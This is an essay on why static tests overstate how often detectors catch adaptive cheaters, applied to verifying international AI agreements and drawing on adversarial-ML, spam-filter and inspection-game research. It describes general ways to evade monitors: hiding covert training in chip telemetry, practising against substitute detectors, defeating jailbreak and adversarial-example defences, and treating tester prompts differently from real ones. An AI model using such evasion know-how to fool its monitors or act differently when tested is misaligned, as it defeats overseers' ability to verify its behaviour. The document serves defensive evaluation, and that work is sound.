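# Adaptive adversaries and the overestimation of detection probability by static testing

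## Detection probability, static tests and cheaters who adapt

Evaluators usually test a detector by running it on known examples of wrongdoing and counting how many it flags. That count can overestimate how often the detector will catch someone who has studied it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an AI chip's power draw, temperature and similar counters once a second to determine whether the chip is training a model. The first version correctly classified 97.6% of the ordinary workloads that were new to it. When the researchers let an evader examine the inner workings of a later, tougher version, the best tactics evaded it up to 94% of the time.

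The general term for such an evader is an adaptive adversary, meaning someone who picks a method after learning how the detector works. Cryptographers have planned for such people since the nineteenth century, and machine learning researchers have studied them for more than a decade. They now matter to the newer work of checking whether states and companies follow rules on AI.

### Why agreements on AI would need checking

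Governments that fear the same risks from AI may still refuse to limit themselves, because each would have to trust the others to do likewise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers were careless about security. A state that takes expensive precautions alone holds back its own industry and still faces the danger from its rivals' systems. It would have more reason to accept limits if it could see that the others were keeping them.

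*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as any tool or procedure that makes one party to an agreement more confident that another is complying, usually because it would expose a violation. The party that checks is the verifier. Baker and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover, a term from computer security. Many Provers would be honest, but detection has to be measured against the cheater, who breaks the rule and tries to hide it. Scher and Thiergart expect the cheater to be a state with ample money and skill, and they list classifying chip activity against such an opponent among the field's core difficulties.

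Baker and colleagues organise the possible checks into six layers. A verification layer is a largely independent means of checking compliance, and a complete one would have to do four jobs: confirm that the declared uses of AI chips really took place as declared, confirm that those uses obey the rules, rule out undeclared work in known computing clusters, and rule out hidden clusters. (A cheater needs to get past only the weakest of the four.)

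| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
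| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate how much computing took place, and secured chips check whether the declared work accounts for it | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through non-public channels | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
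| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues write that the other three layers, on and off the chip, "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on a list of research and infrastructure problems. Several items on the list concern cheaters who adapt. One is developing tests for code and data built specially to fool a partial re-run of the declared work. Another is red teaming, in which testers act as the cheater.

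A government deciding whether to rely on power sensors, for example, will ask how likely the sensors are to catch a violation, and it is easy to answer with a number that means very little.

### What a detection probability depends on

A detection probability is the chance that a layer flags a violation. It depends on the layer, the evasion strategy *s* (the particular way the cheater commits and hides the violation) and the false-alarm rate *α* (the share of compliant activity that the layer wrongly flags). For a given layer, it can be written as *P*(*s*, *α*). This probability changes when the cheater switches strategy or the verifier sets a different false-alarm rate, even if the equipment stays the same.

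The false-alarm rate has to be included because a verifier who flags everything catches every violation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a neural network mislabels them. On a set of small colour photographs, two of the detectors could reach a 70% detection rate only by also flagging 40% of the untouched images. Their designers had not claimed that they would work on such photographs. At those rates, a verifier checking a thousand items, ten of them violations, would get seven true alarms and 396 false ones.

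A monitor's detection rate depends on where the verifier sets the alarm threshold, so two verifiers could truthfully quote different rates for the same monitor. Rahman and Tajdari built a monitor that estimates the probability that a chip is training. At one threshold, it recognised 98.9% of training with 3.06% false alarms. They expect that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than that, while a cloud company would want fewer, for its customers' sake.

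Nuclear inspectors have long attached conditions of this sort to their figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary (2022) gives, as an example of a target, the required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a given period. For plutonium, a significant quantity is eight kilograms. The glossary also separates abrupt diversion, in which a state takes the whole amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes the same total in small fractions over months. An interim inventory check may reveal abrupt diversion, while protracted diversion may show up when inspectors balance the material accounts for the whole period. There is no reason to expect the two detection probabilities to be equal.

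Detection figures also depend on the unit being counted. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Run as a continuous monitor, the method detected all 188 episodes in which training was sharing time with declared work, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work alone. This is close to a model for reporting such results, because it gives the strategy, the detection rate and the false alarms. The paper also reports a detection rate of at least 99.9% for short windows of recording across five evasion strategies. An episode spans many windows, so the two figures measure different things, and neither covers a sixth strategy. If the false alarm rate held for a thousand chips with a monitor each, the verifier would face about 114 false alarms an hour, although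 one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from.

### Static tests

A static test measures detection against a fixed set of violations that nobody designed to defeat the layer being tested. The tester collects violations *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, runs the layer on each, and reports the average of *P*(*s*ᵢ, *α*), weighted by how often each kind of violation appears in the collection.

In research on language models, static tests often consist of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers test defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful material, by reusing published prompts that once worked on an earlier model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly defines static attacks as fixed templates that "do not observe the deployed defense".

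Nasr and colleagues also count some automated searches for new attacks as inadequate tests. In these, developers run a generic search algorithm from earlier work without adapting it to the particular defence. The attacks are new, and the search may even be quite strong, but the method of attack is fixed. For estimating what a determined cheater could do, such a test has much the same defect as a list of old prompts.

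Static tests are still worth running. They take few resources, are repeatable, and can show conclusively that a detector is inadequate, though not that it is adequate. Carlini and Wagner argue that any detector should easily catch attackers who don't know it exists, so one that fails to catch them will also fail against better-informed attackers. A good static result misleads a developer or government that reads it as the detection probability for cheaters in general.

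### The adaptive cheater

An adaptive cheater chooses the evasion strategy after learning how the layer works. How much difference this makes depends on the cheater, so a tester has to state a threat model, which sets out the cheater's assumed knowledge, control, goals and resources. If *S* is the set of strategies that the threat model allows, the worst-case detection probability is the minimum of *P*(*s*, *α*) over *S*. In an adaptive test, the testers know the finished layer and try to find that minimum by looking for ways to defeat that specific layer. The static-to-adaptive gap is the detection rate in a static test minus the rate in an adaptive one. Work on language models usually reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that defeat the defence. For a pure detector, this is one minus the detection rate, so the gap has the same size but the opposite sign.

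Four things about the cheater do most to set the minimum: knowledge, feedback from trial runs, budget, and who moves last.

The classic position on what an attacker should be assumed to know comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He was referring to the material parts of the system, the tables, code books and machines; the correspondents must still keep the key to themselves and be able to change it at will. He reasoned that if many people carry a code book into the field, it may be lost in any engagement, even without treachery. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, that security should rest on the choice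 of keys alone, and the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version: "the enemy knows the system". He adds that in any security system a secret is a place where the system may break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

The argument applies more strongly to verification than to ciphers. An army could at least hope to keep its code book secret, but a state that lets a rival attach devices to its AI chips will insist on examining them first. Baker and colleagues accordingly describe network taps as mutually vetted. The agreement therefore lets a cheater learn how the layer works. The verifier's closest equivalent to a key is whatever it can hide and easily change, such as the random choice of which chips to inspect and when. A trained detector's internal settings fall between the key and the code book, because the verifier can change them by retraining, but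 only with some effort.

Rahman and Tajdari call their evader with full inside knowledge "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a company infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. By Kerckhoffs's standard, though, it is close to the normal planning assumption. They also release the classifier and invite others to attack it. A regulator would presumably use a freshly trained copy, so a real cheater might know less than their evader, but probably not much less about the design.

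Carlini and Wagner give a scale for knowledge with three levels, which others have found useful well beyond images:

- A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the image classifier without being aware that a detector is in place.
- A limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector it is and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector's internal parameters as well, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. Security researchers call this white-box access.

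The three levels of attacker knowledge are nested, so testers don't always need to try all three. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too, and if the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, there is little point in trying the others. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider the limited-knowledge attack interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. For most verification layers, whether a limited-knowledge attack would succeed is an open question.

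Cheaters who adapt learn from the feedback they get on each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees a model's internal states, one who sees only its output scores, and one who sees only the final answer. More detailed feedback makes the search easier, but attackers can learn even from bare refusals. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how this works in jailbreaking: after each failure the attacker rewrites the prompt and gradually finds the defence's boundaries, while the defence usually stays the same and keeps no record of what it blocked. Testers may limit the number of attempts. The adaptive attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) knows a defence's mechanism and decision rules but not its internal weights, and gets up to ten rounds of queries. A state that violates a treaty may get fewer tries than that under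 live conditions, because an alarm could bring inspectors or an accusation, whereas a person who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can often just try again.

In the machine-learning literature, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, see no sense in artificially capping an attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues agree, and they distinguish real computational hardness, like that protecting ciphers, from a defence that a cluster of GPUs can beat in 24 hours. Against the states that Scher and Thiergart have in mind, it likewise seems right not to cap the resources available for *finding* a strategy. However, the threat model should take account of how much *using* a strategy slows the cheater down. *Workload Identification with Physical Side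 Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that hiding training among other work reduces training throughput. A threat model therefore has to cover what the cheater wants, because a strategy that slows the forbidden project so much that the cheater no longer wants it does not belong in *S*, however well it hides.

An estimate of detection probability also has to account for what the cheater controls. Rahman and Tajdari consider two evaders, a cloud customer who controls only the software it runs and an owner who controls the machine's whole software stack. They assume that neither evader can forge the counter readings. That protection would require tamper-resistant hardware, and their detection rates hold only if somebody builds it.

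Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. They add that if the developers change the defence after the test, an adaptive attack must take account of the new version. A developer who patches each hole that the testers find, and then reports that the old attacks no longer work, has gone back to running a static test. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the final check of a model on test data, which its developers must not have used for tuning.

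By this definition, much of the evidence that appears adaptive does not quite qualify. Rahman and Tajdari alternated between evader and monitor for five rounds and retrained the monitor after each, so the final monitor never faced an evader who had studied it. They instead left one family of evasion out of the training data and checked whether the monitor still recognised it. This held-out-strategy test is harder than an ordinary static test because the monitor has not seen the strategy, but it is not fully adaptive because the strategy was designed without access to that monitor.

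### Hard cases

A highly skilled attacker who does not know that the defence exists is not adaptive. This is Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge adversary, using the strongest attack they had. Such attackers sometimes succeed. Athalye and colleagues found that one proposed detector missed adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, even though whoever made them was "entirely oblivious" to the detector. Such a result shows that the original static test was too easy. Adding it to the static-to-adaptive gap would be a mistake, since a better static test would have found the same weakness.

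Detection can also fall without an adversary. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their monitor on a single consumer graphics chip and tried it on data-centre chips, accuracy often dropped below 50%. This is drift, which means that the data in use differ from the data in the test. Drift calls for a different remedy from cheating. Training on a wider range of chips fixed the problem almost completely, and that fix lasts until the hardware changes again, whereas a cheater keeps looking for new gaps. Drift and cheating overlap if a cheater learns that the monitor is weak on a new chip and moves the forbidden work there. The drop in detection might be identical, but because the cheater chose to exploit it, the verifier should expect another such choice after the repair.

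Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that uses knowledge about the defence, and they leave the amount of knowledge to the threat model, so a cheater who knows only the type of detector can count as adaptive. Carlini and Wagner show how partial knowledge can give an attacker much of the advantage of full knowledge. Their limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute detector in the same way as the original, on separate data of similar size and quality, and looks for examples that beat the substitute. Many examples that fool one network also fool another, so some may also beat the original detector. The number that do has to be measured by experiment, and a report of an adaptive test should state the attacker's level of knowledge along with the result.

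A cheater who owns identical hardware is stronger than the three levels suggest. A data-centre operator who has never seen the verifier's classifier nominally has limited knowledge. But the counters that Rahman and Tajdari use are available on every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation, so the operator can watch the same readings that the verifier will get. Sensors outside the chip do not remove the problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* the verifier owns the current probe, but the operator keeps full control of the GPU and could measure current too. The operator lacks the verifier's decision rule but could practise against a substitute. All of this can be done in private before any inspection, with no risk of an alarm. A limit of ten queries is sensible for a hosted web agent but would be misleading here, because it counts only the trials that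 the defender can see. Interviews do not give the cheater the same advantage, because a state can coach its staff but has no copy of the other side's interviewer to practise on.

Finally, some cheaters can tell when a test is under way. They may need to know only the timetable, and nothing about how the detector works. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes a nuclear example, in which a state borrows material from other facilities to replace what it has diverted, just for the duration of an inspection. Baker and colleagues describe an AI version when they discuss checks on public AI products. A dishonest company might recognise the tester's prompts or internet address and treat those requests differently, although they add that recognising tests may be difficult. This kind of cheater is adaptive because its strategy depends on what the verifier does. The instruments may work perfectly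 and correctly show that everything is in order during the test, so improving the detector doesn't help. The verifier has to either monitor continuously or keep the date of the next inspection secret and change it often, as Kerckhoffs did with the key.

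## Why detection falls when the cheater chooses the method

A static test reports an average over the violations that the tester collected, but a cheater needs only one method that works. The argument that the average will be too high has three premises:

1. The layer detects some evasion strategies less often than others.
2. The cheater can find out which ones those are.
3. Switching to one of them costs the cheater less than it gains.

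The more fully these hold, the further actual detection moves from the test average towards the minimum. There are reasonable objections to all three.

### The average and the minimum

Fix the false-alarm rate, so that the detection probability depends only on the strategy, and write it *d*(*s*). The tester uses strategies *s*₁ to *s*ₙ in a mix *Q*, with weights *q*₁ to *q*ₙ that add up to one. Apart from sampling error, the test reports

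*D*(*Q*) = *q*₁*d*(*s*₁) + … + *q*ₙ*d*(*s*ₙ).

Let *m* be the worst-case detection probability, the minimum of *d*(*s*). If the threat model allows every strategy in the test, each *d*(*s*ᵢ) is at least *m*, and so

*D*(*Q*) ≥ *q*₁*m* + … + *q*ₙ*m* = *m*.

No choice of weights can bring the average below the minimum. The two are equal only if the layer detects every strategy in the test at the same rate *m*. A strategy that the tester never thought of can lower *m* but has no effect on *D*(*Q*). (A test could err in the other direction by including methods that no real cheater could use.)

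Suppose that a layer detects five strategies with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40.

| Who chooses the strategy | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| A tester who uses only the first four, equally | 0.95 |
| A tester who uses all five equally | 0.84 |
| A cheater who finds the weak point half the time and otherwise picks at random from the five | 0.62 |
| A cheater who always finds the weak point | 0.40 |

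Adding the weak strategy to the test lowers the reported average by only 0.11, because that strategy makes up a fifth of the mix. The average therefore nearly hides the most important fact the tester has found about the layer, which is that it detects this strategy poorly.

### Whether detection varies and whether cheaters can tell

Ideally, a detector responds to the violation itself, however the cheater carries it out, and some detectors come close to this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on more than 50 image classifiers whose designers had tried to make them robust. Against one classifier, the attacks left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% of the images correctly labelled. Against another, all four figures lay between 59% and 67%. The ranking of the attacks also varied, as an attack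 that works by random trial and error was usually the weakest of the four on small colour photographs and usually the strongest on handwritten digits. An evader therefore needs to know something about the particular detector to choose the best method.

Strategies that look alike can also differ in effect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compares random image distortions with versions optimised to cause errors. Heavy random snow barely affected the classifiers, but lighter snow with optimised flakes caused them to make confident mistakes. A tester who had tried only random snow could have concluded that snow was harmless.

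The second premise can hold even if cheaters start out knowing little about the detector, because they can sometimes learn enough to attack it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they presented efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering a linear classifier well enough to attack it. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, note that attackers who see only a model's final decisions can match those with white-box access if they can make enough queries.

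Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated people who wanted a favourable decision from a secret, fixed classifier and who pooled their results. Secrecy worked well at first, but on credit-card fraud data its advantage disappeared within 100 pooled results, even though one report in twenty was wrong. The simulated people started with a list of the classifiers that might be in use, which must have made learning easier. So secrecy can protect a layer against someone who gets one attempt and can't learn from other people's results, but it offers much less protection against a state that owns the same chips and sensors and can practise in private.

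### When a weak strategy is worth using

Suppose that a violation is worth 10 to the cheater if it goes undetected and costs it 10 if the layer catches it. Let *c* be the cost of evasion. The expected payoff is

10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* − *c* = 10(1 − 2*d*) − *c*,

and compliance pays zero. With a detection probability of 0.95, cheating loses 9 even if evasion is free, so the static test suggests that the layer deters. With the weak strategy, the payoff is 2 − *c*. At an evasion cost of 1 the cheater nets +1 and goes ahead, and at a cost of 3 it nets −1 and complies.

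The half-informed cheater's detection rate of 0.62 gives −2.4, which would deter a cheater who had to go ahead whether or not the search for a weak point succeeded. A cheater who can tell whether the search succeeded will wait until it has found the weak strategy, so the violations that actually take place face a detection rate of 0.40.

The natural objection to the third premise is that evasion has a cost, because a method that hides the violation may also make it less useful to the cheater. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of spammers, who won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. In the example above, any evasion cost over 2 is enough to deter the cheater. The verifier could also raise the penalty. At a detection probability of 0.40, a penalty of more than 15 deters even a cheater with no evasion cost.

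However, costs have less effect on the method chosen by a cheater who has already decided to go ahead. For that cheater, switching from a strategy with a detection probability of 0.90 to one with 0.40 is worth 10, because it raises the chance of gaining 10 instead of losing 10 by 0.50. The cheater would therefore accept a cost of up to 10 to use the weak strategy, five times the cost that deters a cheater who is free to comply. A verifier facing a government that regards the forbidden project as essential should therefore expect a detection probability close to the minimum over a wide range of evasion costs.

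### Detectors tuned on the violations that later test them

The first error arises when the cheater changes methods but the detector stays the same. A second arises earlier, when designers build the detector. They adjust it until it catches a collection of known violations, and then they, or others with the same collection, test it on violations of the same kinds.

Suppose an early version of the layer caught each of the four known strategies 80% of the time and the unknown fifth 40% of the time. The designers then raise the average over the four to 95%. That improvement is real, but an informed cheater uses the fifth strategy and is still caught only 40% of the time. The gap between the tested detection rate and the rate for that cheater has therefore grown from 40 to 55 percentage points. Testing on fresh recordings of the same four strategies would correct for a detector that had memorised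 its examples, but it would not reveal the fifth.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe this problem for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Researchers want to know a classifier's error under the worst permitted change to each image. They usually cannot compute this, so they measure the error under a chosen attack, which is either equal to the worst-case error or lower. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the classifier's obscurity to that attack. Designers who try to reduce the measured error may increase the obscurity and leave the weaknesses in place.

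Thermometer encoding is a defence that recodes the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers trained a classifier that used the encoding against their own attack and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then reduced accuracy to 30% with a stronger attack. A classifier without the encoding, which other researchers had trained against a better attack, kept 47%. The encoding had apparently made the classifier less robust while improving its score.

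Alternating rounds of attack and retraining do not necessarily help. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) reports that, in such rounds, a defence could be very effective against the attack just before it and much less effective against others. Known violations are the obvious place for designers to start tuning a detector. The resulting score is useful for comparing drafts of the detector but is a poor predictor of what it will catch.

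### A different strategy for each violation

The minimum over strategies so far assumes that the cheater uses the same strategy for every violation. If it can choose a new one each time, detection falls further. For example, suppose strategy A has a detection probability of 0.2 for the first violation and 0.8 for the second, and strategy B has the reverse. Either strategy alone averages 0.5, but a cheater who uses A for the first violation and B for the second faces a detection probability of 0.2 both times.

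For any one violation, the lowest detection probability across all strategies is no higher than the probability under any particular strategy. The same is true after averaging over violations, so a cheater who picks the best strategy for each violation is detected no more often, on average, than one who uses the best single strategy for all of them. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend running many attacks and reporting the mean over the best attack for each image.

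In Croce and Hein's results, the four attacks left an average of 47% of images correctly labelled by the classifier on which they differed so widely. The best single attack left 31.2%, and counting an image as lost if any of the four succeeded left 29.4%. Most of the error therefore came from averaging, and choosing the best attack for each image lowered the figure by less than two further percentage points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which also recommends case-by-case reporting, notes that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the case-by-case result.

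The lower figure is appropriate only if the cheater can tell in advance which strategy suits its violation. Someone attacking an image classifier can test attacks on a copy of it. A cheater without a copy may do no better than the best single strategy. If the detector has a random element, the lowest of several results will also include some lucky escapes. For classifiers with a random element, Croce and Hein picked the attack that did best on average over five runs.

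### Spam filters and the last move

Dalvi and colleagues modeled detection as a game between a detector and an evader, with spam as their test case. The filter gains from correct decisions and is penalized for mistakes. The spammer gains 20 when a spam email gets through but takes a penalty for each change to it. The spammer therefore makes the changes with the smallest total penalty that will fool the filter, provided that penalty is less than the gain. Both sides know each other's penalties, and the spammer knows exactly how the filter works.

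One experiment tested a standard spam filter, which weighs the words in a message by how often each appears in spam, on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails. With no tampering, the filter missed 94 of the spam emails, a detection rate of 80%. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408, a detection rate of 15%. It flagged two legitimate emails in each case, so the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

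Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for tampering. For each email, it estimates how likely a spammer would be to turn some other message into this one. It missed 93 spam emails under word-adding and 164 under synonym replacement. The spammer in the word-adding test was still trying to beat the old filter, so by the definitions used here, this was a static test of the new one. The apparent near-complete recovery from word-adding may therefore not hold against a spammer who targets the new filter.

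When the word-adding version of the game continued, the two sides never settled down. Words that the spammer had added in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then treated them as innocent again, and the spammer could return to them. The filter's performance swung between two levels, so a test at any one moment would have measured mainly which side had moved last.

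### Publishing the rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The classifier, called the Jury, publishes its rule. The Contestant then alters its features if it can win acceptance for less than acceptance is worth. The Jury's score depends on judging the Contestant's original features correctly, so it has to choose a rule that will work after everyone has responded to it. Hardt and colleagues chose this setup partly to avoid relying on secrecy, as Kerckhoffs did, since outsiders can often infer a rule from past decisions.

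*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. People have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point uses up a third of the value of being accepted. If the Jury accepts scores of 50 and above, people with 48 or 49 will cheat to get in. If it requires 52, someone with 49 would use up the whole value of acceptance by cheating and doesn't bother, so the Jury makes no mistakes. But qualified people with 50 or 51 now have to raise their scores too. Similarly, a verifier who tightens a threshold to allow for evasion makes compliant operators do more to prove their compliance.

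The Jury can set the bar this neatly only if it knows what alterations cost. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a class of costs they call separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. The Jury may not need to know the costs precisely, though. Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave their method the wrong costs in a test on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, and it still beat a standard classifier as long as spammers did at least a little gaming.

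Whether the verifier leads or follows depends partly on how quickly it can adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker who keeps reacting to how people adapt can become the follower instead of the leader. The operator of a software filter can do this, while a verifier whose sensors must stay in sealed equipment for years has little choice but to lead.

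### When the gap closes

If a layer detects every available strategy equally often, its average detection rate equals its minimum, and the cheater gains nothing by choosing. Such a layer can still be useless. For example, a device that raises an alarm at random 30% of the time has the same detection rate under static and adaptive testing.

The gap also closes if the violation necessarily produces the signal that the layer measures. Hardt and colleagues mention spam whose purpose is to deliver a link to malicious software. The spammer can easily change the wording, but removing the link defeats the purpose. A filter that relied on the link alone would leave the spammer no easier way to evade it. Such signals are valuable, but a designer's belief that a signal is unavoidable needs testing.

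The verifier's remaining option is to make the checks unpredictable. Suppose it has two detectors and can use only one per inspection. The first catches method A with probability 0.90 and method B with probability 0.40, and the second does the reverse. A cheater that knows which detector is coming can choose the method that detector catches with probability 0.40. If the verifier tosses a coin to choose the detector before each inspection, either method is caught with probability 0.65. In the earlier incentives example, this changes the cheater's payoff from +2 to −3 before evasion costs, even if the cheater knows both detectors and the odds. Randomizing works only because the detectors have different weaknesses.

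Geary and Gouk prove that the best random mix of classifiers is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed classifier is a mix with all the weight on one member. The people in their model know the mix but not which classifier they will get. Some could beat either classifier, but beating both would take too much effort, so they have to gamble on one. Others decide that half a chance isn't worth the effort and don't try. People whom one classifier already accepts have less reason to try to beat the other. On three datasets, mixing two classifiers raised accuracy by up to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15. The benefit appeared only when gaming took a moderate amount of effort, because everyone games the classifier when it takes almost none and nobody does when it takes too much.

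The verifier must also follow the rule it announces. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the people are qualified, half are not, and an unqualified person can pass as qualified for half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule is right only 50% of the time, because everyone ends up looking the same. If the Jury instead promises to accept everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't, nobody gains by faking, and it is right 75% of the time. But once people stop faking, the Jury could be right every time by breaking its promise and rejecting everyone who looks unqualified. If people expect that, they start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove, for a broad class of costs, that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the Jury a reason to break its promise. Geary and Gouk suggest that the randomness may have to be audited or publicly verifiable.

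Arms-control theorists have studied the same problem as inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes models for finding the best inspection scheme, assuming that any violation will be carried out strategically. In the simplest such game, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), no pair of predictable choices is stable. If inspection is certain, violation is pointless, but if nobody violates, inspection is a waste, and without inspection violation becomes attractive again. Both sides therefore act at random, and some violations occur. The inspector can improve on this by committing to a random schedule in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), where the inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, this commitment leads the inspected party to obey the rules as long as any visits remain.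 The inspected party in this game can count the visits, so it knows when none are left.

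## How far detection rates have fallen in machine learning

Theory predicts that detection rates will be lower against adaptive adversaries than in static tests, but not how much lower. The longest series of measurements comes from machine learning, where researchers have spent about a decade attacking one another's defences and publishing the results. In some cases the gap between static and adaptive results was nearly as large as possible.

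### Altered images, 2017 to 2020

The early measurements concern adversarial examples. An image classifier uses pixel values to score each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate how slightly lightening or darkening a pixel would change each score. By making many tiny changes that all favour a wrong label, the attacker can usually get the classifier to mislabel an image that looks unchanged to a person. Researchers measure the size of the alteration as distortion, the distance between the altered image and the original. A good defence would force the attacker to distort the image enough for people to notice.

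By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had gone badly, and several groups tried to detect the images instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues built one of the ten detectors by making adversarial versions of the training images and retraining the classifier with one extra label, "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of new adversarial examples from a strong attack that ignored the detector, and it gave the correct digit label to half of those it missed. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the same retrained network. Every attempt succeeded, so the detection rate fell from 98.5% to zero. The average distortion rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

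Keeping the network's internal settings secret would hardly have helped, because an attacker who practised on a substitute network, trained on separate data, succeeded 98% of the time. That attack needed a distortion of 5.3, only slightly more than the 5.1 the same method needed against a network with no detector.

Some of the other detectors responded to different features of the images than their designers thought. One worked on the digits because the border pixels in those images are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed them. It could not tell altered colour photographs from untouched ones, because they have no such border. Another detector caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. When tested against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade it, it caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. An attack designed to evade it defeated it completely. Part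 of the fall in its detection rate therefore came from the weakness of the first static test, and the rest from adaptation.

The detector that held up best ran each image through the network 30 times, with different parts switched off at random, and flagged images on which the results disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They then worked out why the attack's search had stalled, gave it a different goal, and succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack needed about five times the usual distortion on colour photographs, but people still could not see the changes. A tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported an adaptive detection rate of 60%.

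Over all ten detectors, five added no robustness against tailored attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of them made it hard to calculate which pixel changes would help an attacker. That stops the usual search, but the harmful changes still exist, and the researchers found other ways to reach them. They got past six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% of the images correctly labelled, and they dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that averaged over the random choices, and accuracy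 fell to zero.

By 2020, the designers of almost every new defence ran their own adaptive test on it, which had been rare in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and defeated all of them, although nearly all had already been tested adaptively. Often the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the new results.

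One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked how far the network's scores moved. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% and had tried an attack built to tolerate the noise. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores resembled those of an ordinary photograph. Detection fell to 17% for one version of the detector and 10% for another. After one refinement to the attack, it fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged unaltered images.

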